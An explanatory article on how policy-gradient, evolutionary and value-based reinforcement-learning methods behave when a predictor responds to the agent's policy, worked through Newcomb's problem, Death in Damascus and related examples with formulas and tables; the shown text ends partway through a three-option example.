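# How policy-gradient and evolutionary optimisers behave when a predictor reads the policy

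## What is a predictor environment, and what does it mean to optimise a policy?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. The agent's policy, usually written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. In standard theory, the environment responds to each action with a reward and a new situation. The probabilities of these outcomes are fixed and depend only on the current situation and the action, so the policy affects them only through the actions it produces.

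In a predictor environment, rewards or transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action taken, because something in the environment responds to the policy itself. This predictor may be a person who has watched the agent before, or a program that inspects its code. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers cannot tell which it picked, so they behave the same way around it on both kinds of day, and careful driving gives better results because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. Now suppose that many such cars are on the road and that all of them always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off, which makes journeys much longer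 and removes some of the safety benefit. The first case compares two actions under one policy, so its result does not carry over to a change of policy.

Engineers often find policies by direct search, in which they score a policy by the reward it earns and then adjust it to improve that score. In a predictor environment, this can lead to different behaviour from comparing one action with another. It also matters whether the search method measures the score it is meant to improve.

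### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known predictor problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast this choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. The agent knows all this, and nothing can now change what the boxes contain.

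| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that two standard principles of choice conflict here. Dominance favours two-boxing, because it pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the predictor forecast. But expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, can favour one-boxing if the probabilities reflect the predictor's reliability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected utilities (in pounds) for an agent who is 95 per cent confident in the forecast. One-boxing gives 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing gives 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000.

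Death in Damascus starts from an old tale. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him to expect a visit the next day. He rides through the night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting, because the appointment was in Aleppo all along. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made a decision problem of it in 1978. Death forecasts where the man will be and goes there, and the man survives only if he is in the other city. The more he inclines towards one city, the better the other one looks. Bell and colleagues count survival as 10 and death as 0:

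| | Death expects Damascus | Death expects Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

No row here is better in both columns, which makes the problem a useful test for policies that randomise.

### Three decision theories

Philosophers disagree about which calculation should guide a choice in problems like these. Three of their answers give a standard to compare training results against.

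Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act whose performance would lead it to expect the best outcome. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sum this up as choosing the action with the best "news value". One-boxing would be very good news about the opaque box, so the agent one-boxes.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the calculation on a causal graph. The agent cuts the links between the action and its causes, sets the action directly, and follows the effects forward. The forecast is not one of those effects, so the causal agent two-boxes.

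Under updateless decision theory, which goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent chooses a policy, which is a mapping from observations to actions. It picks the policy that is best by the beliefs it held before observing anything, and then keeps to it. Such an agent one-boxes, even when both boxes are transparent and it can see the million. Evidential and causal agents both take the two boxes in that variant.

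All three theories assume an agent that already understands its situation and reasons its way to a choice. A learning algorithm starts without that understanding, so to study one we need to put the stories in a form it can run on.

### The Newcomblike decision process

Researchers usually model an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. T and R take states and actions as inputs. Bell and colleagues add the policy as a further input, giving T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π), and call the result a Newcomblike decision process. If T and R don't depend on π, it is an ordinary Markov decision process.

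The functions are defined even for actions that π never takes, so we can ask what two-boxing would earn against a predictor that has read a policy of pure one-boxing. The response to π can also take any form. Game theorists normally assume that the other players respond in whatever way serves them best, but Bell and colleagues wanted to allow for people who reason badly about rare disasters or have only a rough idea of how a car drives.

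This version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and a single step. Let p be the probability that the policy one-boxes. With probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing and the opaque box holds 10. The transparent box always holds 5.

| | Predictor expects one-boxing (probability p) | Predictor expects two-boxing (probability 1 − p) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
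| Two-box | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

This predictor behaves as if it drew its own sample from the agent's action probabilities. It is a *policy-reading predictor*, which responds to the action probabilities, or to its own samples from them, and not to the action the agent draws. A *realised-action predictor* makes a forecast that is correlated with the action actually drawn, for example because it knows the random seed. Most versions of Newcomb's problem have a realised-action predictor with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent these versions, since each action then has its own fixed odds of finding the box full. They think the policy-reading version is more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can still predict the distribution from which it chooses.

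A policy-reading predictor may also be unreliable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). This is equivalent to drawing a sample from the policy and misreporting it with probability 1 − α. The predictor's probability equals p when α = 1, and it is always 0.5 when α = 0.5, so the environment then no longer depends on the policy.

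Average rewards in these examples change smoothly with p. Bell and colleagues mainly study such continuous processes, partly for mathematical convenience and partly because they expect continuity in practice. A predictor may be unable to extract exact probabilities from code, but it can estimate them by running the agent many times. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further by letting the environment simulate the agent on histories that never happened. One example rewards the agent for ignoring rewards, giving +1 if the agent would have acted the same way had all its earlier rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise.

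### Scoring a policy and scoring an action

The *ex ante expected return*, J(π), is the average reward of a policy when the environment responds to that same policy. The *action value under a fixed policy*, q_π(a), is the expected reward of action a while the environment goes on responding to π. In a problem with one state, the first is a weighted average of the second:

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) q_π(a)

For the Newcomb problem in the table, q_π is 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing. If an agent one-boxes four times in five, then p = 0.8, the action values are 8 and 13, and J is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 13 = 9. Two-boxing has the higher action value, but two-boxing more often would lower J, because the agent earns 13 only against a predictor that usually expects one-boxing. J is highest when the agent always one-boxes, while an agent that always two-boxed would find the opaque box empty and earn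 5.

This cannot happen in an ordinary one-state problem, because q_π(a) does not depend on the policy there, so moving probability towards the action with the higher value always raises J.

### Adjusting the policy directly

To optimise a policy, in the sense that matters here, is to search for the π with the highest J. The search needs a policy that a computer can adjust by degrees, so programmers let it depend on a set of numbers, the parameters θ, and write π_θ. A common choice is the softmax policy, which gives each action a parameter called a logit and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. With two actions, only the difference between the logits matters, and one number is enough:

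p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the agent one-boxes half the time, at θ = 2 about 88 per cent of the time, and at θ = −2 about 12 per cent. No finite θ makes the agent certain to one-box or certain to two-box.

Gradient ascent improves the parameters in small steps. At each step the learner finds the gradient of J, which is the direction in parameter space where J rises fastest, and moves a little way along it:

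θ ← θ + η ∇J(θ)

where η sets the size of the step. Consider a choice between two buttons with no predictor, one paying 1 and the other paying 0, and let p be the probability of pressing the first. Then J = p, and the slope of J with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Starting from θ = 0, the slope is 0.25. A step with η = 1 takes θ to 0.25 and p from 0.50 to about 0.56. Progress slows as the policy nears certainty, because at p = 0.99 the slope has fallen to about 0.01.

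With a predictor present, θ affects J both by changing how often the agent takes each action and by changing how the predictor responds. Exact gradient ascent on J follows the gradient that combines both effects. Practical algorithms estimate this gradient from sampled actions and rewards, and a given estimate may not capture both effects.

Some direct methods do not use a gradient. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) classes both gradient-free policy optimisation and policy-gradient methods as policy-based learning. An evolution strategy, for instance, adds random noise to the parameters, scores each perturbed policy by its total reward, and moves the parameters towards those of the better policies.

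### Learners that estimate action values

The main alternative is to learn how good each action is and let the policy follow from that. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the distinction, value-based methods define the policy implicitly through a value function, while policy optimisation represents it explicitly and tunes its parameters. Q-learning is a classic value-based method. It keeps an estimate Q(a) for each action in each state. In a one-state problem with no future to consider, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest reward r:

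Q(a) ← (1 − η) Q(a) + η r

A separate rule turns the estimates into behaviour. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but tries something else on a small fraction ε of occasions. A softmax agent, as Bell and colleagues use the term, picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(a)/β). The "temperature" β normally falls towards zero, so the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate more and more often. The formula resembles the softmax policy whose logit gradient ascent adjusts, but the exponents here come from estimates of action value, which the learner does not tune to raise J.

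In ordinary environments, the choice between learning action values and optimising the policy directly is often practical. The course text *Policy Gradient Methods*, for example, recommends direct optimisation for continuous actions, such as steering angles, because finding the action with the highest estimated value can take a lot of computation. In a predictor environment, the choice also matters because Q-values score individual actions rather than whole policies. If the policy stabilises and the learner keeps trying every action, its estimates can at best approach q_π, which measures each action's rewards under the predictor's current response.

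The resting points of such a learner correspond to an idea that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey brought into decision theory. Jeffrey wanted evidential decision theory to agree with causal decision theory about Newcomb's problem, and to that end separated the decision from the act it selects. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* defines a ratifiable act informally as one that is optimal if chosen. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act. A policy is then *ratifiable* if it uses only actions that are best given that the environment responds to that policy, or in symbols:

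π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) = max_b q_π(b | s)

In the one-state Newcomb problem, the action value of two-boxing is 5 higher than that of one-boxing at every p, so the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

An environment can have several ratifiable policies with different expected rewards. Bell and colleagues give the example of a coordination game in which the agent's partner draws its action from the same policy. The agent gets 2 if both pick a, 1 if both pick b, and nothing otherwise. If the policy picks a with probability x, the action values are 2x for a and 1 − x for b. Always choosing a is ratifiable and gets 2. Always choosing b is also ratifiable, because switching to a while the partner still picks b would get nothing, but it gets only 1. The mixture x = 1/3 is ratifiable too, because it makes the two action values equal, and its expected reward is only 2/3.

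Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate for every action and its choices become greedy in the limit, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In this Newcomb problem, that means two-boxing. Their analysis does not cover learners that adjust the policy's parameters directly, and they list policy-gradient algorithms among the topics for further work.

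## Why does maximising expected return over policies favour one-boxing?

A value-based learner ends up two-boxing in the Newcomb problem because it compares the two actions under a single policy. A search for the policy with the highest expected return J instead evaluates each policy against a predictor that has responded to it. We can calculate J exactly here, leaving aside how a learner would estimate it.

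Weighting the two action values, 10p and 10p + 5, by how often the agent takes each action gives

J(p) = p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

J rises linearly from 5 for a policy that always two-boxes to 10 for one that always one-boxes. The best policy therefore always one-boxes, even though two-boxing yields 5 more at every fixed p.

To see how both can be true, let m be the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing, and treat it for a moment as separate from p. The agent's average reward is then

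V(p, m) = 10m + 5(1 − p)

Every available policy has m = p, and the best of these is p = 1. If m were fixed, p = 0 would be best, and two-boxing against a predictor certain to expect one-boxing would earn 15. No policy can earn 15, however, because always two-boxing makes m equal to 0.

Writing the policy into the formula twice like this is standard. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the value of running one policy in the environment that another policy induces, and sets the two policies equal before maximising. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) does the same for supervised learning, with one set of parameters for the model and another for the data that people produce in response to it.

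The result does not depend on the small payoffs. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student asks the computer scientist Scott Aaronson why the agent can't escape the paradox by flipping a coin. Aaronson supposes that the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p that the agent one-boxes. With the original dollar amounts, the expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is again highest at p = 1.

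As Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Nozick's predictor instead leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Always one-boxing is still the best policy under that rule, and it earns 10 with our payoffs. But every policy that mixes the two actions earns only 5(1 − p), so J falls as p rises and then jumps to 10 at p = 1. A softmax policy with finite θ always mixes, so it can't reach the best policy, and gradient ascent on J would push it towards two-boxing.

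### The action term and the predictor term

In the version without Nozick's rule, raising p changes J in two ways. The agent gives up the transparent box more often, which lowers the average reward by 5 per unit of p. This is the *action term*, the part of the change that comes from shifting probability between actions while the predictor's response stays fixed. The predictor also expects one-boxing more often, which raises the average reward by 10 per unit of p. This is the *predictor term*. Together they give

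dJ/dp = −5 + 10 = 5

The same split holds for any one-state problem in which the action values change smoothly with the policy. J is the sum of π(a) q_π(a) over the actions, and both factors can depend on the parameter θ, so the product rule gives

dJ/dθ = Σ_a q_π(a) dπ(a)/dθ + Σ_a π(a) dq_π(a)/dθ

The sum containing dπ(a)/dθ is the action term, and the sum containing dq_π(a)/dθ is the predictor term. In an ordinary one-state problem the predictor term is zero.

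With the softmax policy p = σ(θ), both terms are multiplied by p(1 − p). At θ = 0 the action term is −1.25 and the predictor term is +2.5, so the slope of J is 1.25. One step of exact gradient ascent with η = 1 raises θ to 1.25 and p from 0.50 to about 0.78, which increases the average reward from 7.5 to about 8.9.

A small shift towards one-boxing raises J when the predictor term outweighs the action term. If the opaque box can hold M and the transparent box always holds K, then per unit of p the predictor term is M and the action term is −K, so the shift raises J whenever M is larger than K. In the self-driving car example, the action term for careful driving is positive and the predictor term is negative.

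The split also applies to large policy changes and to environments with many states. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gap between the best policy and a weaker one as the sum of a "performance difference" and a "performative shift". The performance difference compares the two policies in the environment that the weaker one induces. The performative shift is the further change in the best policy's value when the environment responds to that policy instead.

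Suppose the weaker policy always two-boxes. Switching to one-boxing while the opaque box stays empty lowers the reward from 5 to 0, so the performance difference is −5. When the predictor responds by filling the opaque box, the reward rises from 0 to 10, so the performative shift is +10. The two terms sum to +5, so one-boxing returns 5 more than two-boxing.

With many states, the performative shift includes changes in rewards and in where each action leads. Basu and colleagues also show that if rewards and transition probabilities change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in policy, those multiples limit the size of the shift. The shift therefore cannot be large when the environment responds only weakly. In that case, an action with a large advantage under a fixed policy is likely to be favoured when comparing policies too.

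The main practical example is a bank that approves loans by credit score. The bank's approval rate gradually changes the average score of the people who apply. In a simulation, the best approval threshold for the original applicants earned a different average return from the best threshold after the population had responded.

This work belongs to performative reinforcement learning, which studies environments that change in response to the deployed policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced the field. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest J, and *performatively stable* if it is the best policy in the environment that it induces. In the Newcomb problem, always one-boxing is performatively optimal, and always two-boxing is performatively stable. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*,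 Mandal (2026) notes that a rival policy in the test for stability "does not receive its own performative effect". The test therefore leaves out the change in the predictor's response that gives one-boxing its higher return.

### What the predictor tracks

The predictor term is positive in the Newcomb problem because m rises with p. Whether m rises with p depends on what the predictor tracks, which may be the agent's action probabilities, the predictor's own samples from the policy, the action the agent itself draws, or something fixed before the search starts to vary the policy.

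A predictor that knows the action probabilities can respond to them by any rule. If f(p) is the probability that it fills the opaque box, then

J(p) = 10f(p) + 5(1 − p)

Always one-boxing earns 10f(1) and always two-boxing earns 10f(0) + 5, so one-boxing earns more if f(1) − f(0) is greater than 0.5. This means that switching completely from two-boxing to one-boxing must raise the chance of a full box by more than 50 percentage points. A mixture can't beat both pure policies if f is a straight line, but it sometimes can if f is curved or has a threshold.

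A predictor that runs the agent's program once and predicts the resulting action has f(p) = p, so J is again 5 + 5p. If the predictor instead runs the program three times and predicts the majority action, f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. This function is also 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, so always one-boxing still earns 10 and always two-boxing still earns 5.

If the predictor makes mistakes, f is flatter. Aryal and colleagues use a noisy predictor with accuracy α, for which f(1) − f(0) is 2α − 1. With payoffs of 10 and 5, one-boxing earns more when this difference exceeds 0.5, which requires α above 0.75. Aryal and colleagues put only 1 in the transparent box, which lowers the threshold for α to 0.55. Their agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It calculated the value of each policy in a list of candidates, taking the predictor's response into account,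 and chose the best. In simulation it two-boxed when α was below 0.55 and one-boxed when α was above it, as the formula implies. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same.

### Predictors of the realised action

A forecast may also carry information about the particular action that the agent draws, beyond the probabilities in its policy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a game of rock-paper-scissors between Alice and a robot that picks each move with probability one third. In "mixed-strategy simulation", Alice learns these probabilities, which don't help her. In "pure-strategy simulation", she can also predict the robot's random numbers, so she knows its next move and wins every time.

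The timing of the random choice also matters. Suppose the robot's owner, Bob, picks at random between three robots, each of which can play only one move. Alice then learns the move from either type of simulation, because Bob chooses before she examines the robot.

In the Newcomb problem, suppose that the forecast matches the agent's actual choice with probability α, whichever action the agent takes and whatever its policy. One-boxing then earns 10α on average. Two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 5, or 15 − 10α. One-boxing is better when

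10α > 15 − 10α

which again means α > 0.75. If the predictor is better at recognising one type of agent than the other, one-boxing wins when the two accuracies add up to more than 1.5.

The threshold is the same as for the noisy policy-reading predictor, and in fact J is the same function of p in both cases. The action values are very different, as the figures for an accuracy of 0.9 show:

| Predictor with accuracy 0.9 | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Action term | Predictor term | J(p) |
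|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-reading | 8p + 1 | 8p + 6 | −5 | +8 | 6 + 3p |
| Realised-action | 9 | 6 | +3 | 0 | 6 + 3p |

An optimiser that maximises expected return J exactly will one-box against both predictors. A learner that compares action values will one-box against the realised-action predictor but two-box against the policy-reading one. An estimator that leaves out the predictor term will likewise do well against the realised-action predictor and badly against the policy-reading one.

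With Newcomb's original amounts, the threshold is far lower. Neal calculates that evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 0.5005, though Neal argues that two-boxing is the rational choice in realistic cases. Even crude predictors can be that accurate. Aaronson wrote a simple program to guess which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right between 70 and 80 per cent of the time for most people, though one student held it to 50 per cent. With payoffs of 10 and 5, an accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent would be close to the threshold for one-boxing.

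A predictor's overall success rate is not enough to establish whether it tracks a participant's policy or their action. In an example from Neal, half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, using a random device that the predictor cannot foresee. The predictor can tell which group a participant belongs to and always forecasts the action that participant is more likely to take, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor expects one-boxing, whatever the outcome of the random draw. This predictor therefore reads the policy, because its forecast is correlated with the action across the whole population but not within any single policy.

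The same reasoning limits how accurate a predictor can be. If the agent's random draw is independent of everything the predictor knows, the forecast is correct with probability

pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)

If an agent one-boxes with probability p, the accuracy of a predictor that reads the policy but not the agent's random bits is at most the larger of p and 1 − p. For example, if the agent one-boxes 80 per cent of the time, the predictor can be right at most 80 per cent of the time. Predicting the action perfectly therefore requires either an agent that does not randomise or a predictor with access to the agent's random bits.

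A predictor may easily get access to a program's source of randomness. A program that uses a pseudo-random generator will make the same choice again if someone runs it with the same seed and inputs. Neal imagines a person in a similar position, who decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The choice seems random to that person until they do the sum, but a predictor that could simulate their thoughts accurately might foresee the answer. Predicting a physical coin flip would also require an accurate simulation of the person's surroundings.

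### Predictors that read something fixed

A predictor may instead base its forecast on something that does not change during the search, such as an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent from a previous stage of training). Then m is a constant, and

J(p) = 10m + 5 − 5p

The predictor term is zero and the action term is −5, so J is higher for two-boxing. If the checkpoint one-boxed with probability 0.8 and the predictor fills the box at that rate, always one-boxing earns 8 on average and always two-boxing earns 13. An optimiser that learns to two-box here has correctly maximised its objective.

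The advantage disappears if the predictor later updates to a new checkpoint. Suppose the predictor first reads a checkpoint that always one-boxes. The best policy against a full box is to two-box, which earns 15. Once the predictor reads this new policy, the box is empty and two-boxing earns only 5. Two-boxing is still the best response to an empty box, so further rounds of optimisation don't change the policy. Mandal and colleagues studied this procedure, in which each round optimises against the environment induced by the last deployed policy. They proved that a regularised version converges to a performatively stable policy under certain assumptions about how the environment responds. In the Newcomb problem, the stable policy is to two-box, which earns half as much as the optimal policy.

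The outcome can change if the agent plays repeatedly and maximises its total reward over all rounds. Suppose the predictor always reads the policy from the previous round, so that the agent's current policy affects the next prediction but not the current one. One-boxing then lowers the current round's reward by 5 and raises the next round's by 10, which is discounted to 10γ. The agent therefore gains from one-boxing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

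In a comment on Finnveden (2019), *Formalising decision theory is hard*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy similarly expected a suitable learning agent to settle on one-boxing if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, because the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled. Kosoy expected the agent to settle on two-boxing if the predictor only analyses its source code. Abram Demski replied that an agent that discounts the future may two-box even when the predictor learns from its past choices, because the immediate gain can outweigh the later rewards from one-boxing if encounters are far apart. Kosoy agreed that such an agent should two-box.

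Source code can likewise stay fixed during training when the predictor reads the training program and works out what sort of agent it will produce. Updates to θ don't change the program, so two-boxing has the higher J throughout the run. A designer choosing between training programs has a different objective, because the predictor responds to the designer's choice. If the predictor is accurate, a program that produces a one-boxing agent earns 10, while one that produces a two-boxing agent earns 5.

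## When is a randomised policy better than any fixed action?

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, if the agent can see which state it is in. With one state, J is a weighted average of the values of the fixed actions, so no mixture can do better than always taking the action with the highest value. With many states, the same argument applies to one state at a time, because replacing a mixture with the best action in one state never lowers the value of another.

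In a predictor environment, the action values change with the weights, so J can be curved and its highest point may lie between the pure policies, which always take the same action. Bell and colleagues show that in some Newcomblike decision processes every optimal policy randomises. They also note that an optimal policy always exists if the process is continuous, but may not exist if the environment's response jumps.

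### Death in Damascus

Suppose that the man stays in Damascus with probability p, and that Death draws a separate sample from the same policy to decide where to wait. Staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 10p, so

J(p) = p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p)

A man who always stays or always flees is certain to die, so J is 0. J is highest, at 5, when he stays half the time (p = 1/2), which gives him an even chance of surviving. If he stays four times in five, J falls to 3.2, because Death usually waits in the city he is more likely to choose.

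Bell and colleagues also use an asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. Let x be the probability of going to Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth 10 − 5x and Damascus is worth 10x, which gives

J(x) = x(10 − 5x) + (1 − x) × 10x = 20x − 15x²

J is highest at x = 2/3, where its slope, 20 − 30x, is zero. Its value there is about 6.67, compared with 5 for always going to Aleppo, 0 for always staying in Damascus and 6.25 for an even mixture.

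Suppose an agent has two actions and the predictor draws one sample from its policy. The result is a match if the agent takes the predicted action, and a mismatch otherwise. A mixture beats both pure policies exactly when the average reward of the two mismatches is higher than the reward of each match. In both versions of Death in Damascus, the mismatches average 10 and no match gives more than 5, so a mixture is better. In the Newcomb problem, the mismatches give 15 and 0, an average of 7.5, while a match on one-boxing gives 10, so mixing doesn't help.

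Randomising can even lower an agent's reward. Bell and colleagues describe rock-paper-scissors where the opponent picks each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. An even mixture earns −3 on average. An agent that always plays rock draws every round and earns 0, because this opponent copies the agent's policy instead of trying to beat it.

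In Death in Damascus, the action term and the predictor term are equal because going to Aleppo when Death expects Damascus gives the same reward as going to Damascus when Death expects Aleppo. In the asymmetric version, each term is 10 − 15x. Both terms therefore reach zero at the best policy, and a learner that compares action values can find it. Bell and colleagues ran a softmax agent on the asymmetric version many thousands of times, lowering its temperature at different rates. It reliably settled on going to Aleppo two thirds of the time if the temperature fell slowly enough. An ε-greedy agent that keeps exploring can't settle in the original version, because it always favours one city and so never mixes evenly. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent, which scores whole policies, also behaved optimally in both versions.

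The two terms can also balance at a mixture that no comparison of action values would support. In another example from Bell and colleagues, the first action always pays 1 more than the second, but both rewards fall by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first action. Therefore

J(p) = p − 100(p − 1/2)²

The best policy takes the first action with probability only 0.505, even though that action is better, because the environment penalises any policy that is far from an even mixture.

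### Thresholds in Newcomb's problem

Mixing can help in the Newcomb problem if the predictor does something other than draw one sample. Suppose that it reads the action probabilities and fills the opaque box whenever p, the probability of one-boxing, is at least 1/2. Neal mentions a similar convention, under which a forecast of one-boxing counts as correct if the participant one-boxes with a probability of at least 1/2. With our payoffs,

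J(p) = 5(1 − p) if p < 1/2

J(p) = 10 + 5(1 − p) if p ≥ 1/2

The best policy is to one-box with probability 1/2, which earns 12.5 on average, compared with 10 for always one-boxing. One-boxing half the time is just enough to get the box filled, and the agent takes the extra 5 the other half of the time.

Gradient ascent cannot detect the threshold in advance, because J has a slope of −5 everywhere except at the jump. A softmax policy that starts at θ = 2 one-boxes with probability p = 0.88. Exact gradient ascent with η = 1 lowers p to 0.81, 0.67 and then 0.40. J rises from 10.6 to 10.9 and 11.6, then drops to about 3.0 when the third step crosses the threshold. The slope is also −5 below the threshold, so further steps lead towards two-boxing and a reward of 5. A search that averages J over nearby policies, as evolution strategies do, can detect the jump.

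If the predictor required p to be strictly greater than 1/2, there would be no best policy. J would approach 12.5 as p fell towards 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 the box would be empty and J would be 2.5.

### A majority of three samples

A predictor that runs the agent's program three times and forecasts the majority action fills the box with probability 3p² − 2p³. This gives

J(p) = 10(3p² − 2p³) + 5(1 − p)

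dJ/dp = 60p(1 − p) − 5

The slope is zero where p(1 − p) = 1/12, at p ≈ 0.09 and p ≈ 0.91.

| Probability of one-boxing | Chance of a full box | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | 4.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.91 | 0.98 | 10.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.00 |

The best policy two-boxes about 9 per cent of the time. Occasional two-boxing helps because one two-boxing sample out of three can't form a majority. If the agent two-boxes with a small probability ε, it gains an average of 5ε from the transparent box, but the opaque box is empty only if at least two of the three samples two-box, which has a probability of about 3ε². For small enough ε, the gain is larger than the loss.

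The same flatness at the other end makes always two-boxing a local maximum. When the agent almost always two-boxes, a little more one-boxing hardly ever produces a majority, and it reduces the payoff by 5 per unit of p. Exact gradient ascent that starts below p ≈ 0.09 therefore moves towards always two-boxing and earns about 5, even though it follows the complete gradient of J.

Neal analyses this predictor using Newcomb's original amounts. The best policy two-boxes about one time in 6,000 and earns eight cents more on average than the $1,000,000 from always one-boxing. The trap also shrinks, to values of p below about 0.00017.

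Neal's predictor samples by simulating a person's thoughts, and the participant can't tell whether they are the real person or one of the three simulations. With probability 1/4 they are real, and one-boxing costs $1,000. With probability 3/4 they are simulated, and their choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing then gains $1,000,000. The two sides balance when

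(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 = (1/4) × 1,000

This is the condition for the slope of J to be zero. At the higher of its two solutions, the balance is also stable, because a participant who leaned further towards one-boxing would then do better by two-boxing, and vice versa.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses a noisy predictor of this kind. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other or testify against her. Theodora faces the choice twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. Each time, Theodora acts as if she had sampled Dorothea's policy three times. She follows the majority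 with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite.

Always cooperating and always defecting both give Dorothea about 2.08. The best policy cooperates with a probability of about 0.88 and gives her about 2.19. J is lowest near 0.36, at about 1.68, so gradient ascent from any lower starting probability would end in always defecting. She loses much less from that here than in the Newcomb problem, because always defecting earns almost as much as the best policy.

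### Predictors that penalise randomising

Nozick's rule leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Always one-boxing is then the best policy, but the gradient at every mixed policy points away from it, towards two-boxing. Neal considers the rule unmotivated and compares it to one that empties the box whenever the participant's reasoning involves logarithms. People commonly randomise in games, and Neal sees no reason to forbid it here.

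A predictor that can only run the agent's program has no direct way to check for randomising. It could, however, run the program n times and fill the box only if every run one-boxes, which gives

J(p) = 10pⁿ + 5(1 − p)

For n of 2 or more, this curve falls and then rises, so the best policy is to always one-box. Gradient ascent reaches that policy only if it starts at a p above the curve's lowest point, which is at p = 0.25 for two runs, 0.50 for four, 0.72 for ten and 0.95 for a hundred. As the predictor gets better at detecting randomising, the learner has to start closer to pure one-boxing. Nozick's rule is the limit, in which no mixed starting point is close enough.

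Gradient ascent can still move towards the best policy when a predictor reacts to even the slightest chance of an action. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if the agent would drink it with any positive probability. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100 and not drinking is worth 0. If p is the probability of drinking, then J is −100p, so gradient ascent moves towards the best policy, which is never to drink. A softmax policy never reaches p = 0, so the wine is always poisoned, but the expected harm approaches zero as p does. Under Nozick's rule, by contrast, the agent loses the full 10 if it has even a tiny chance of two-boxing.

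An agent may also do best by randomising in spite of a penalty. Cooper and colleagues show this with an offer that has three options. The agent may pay $1 to take box 1, pay $1 to take box 2, or take neither. The predictor runs four simulations of the agent and fills the boxes as follows:

| What the simulations do | What the predictor does |
|---|---|
| All four take box 1 | Puts $3 in box 2 |
| All four take box 2 | Puts $3 in box 1 |
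| All four take neither | Puts $3 in a box chosen at random |
| They differ | Leaves both boxes empty |

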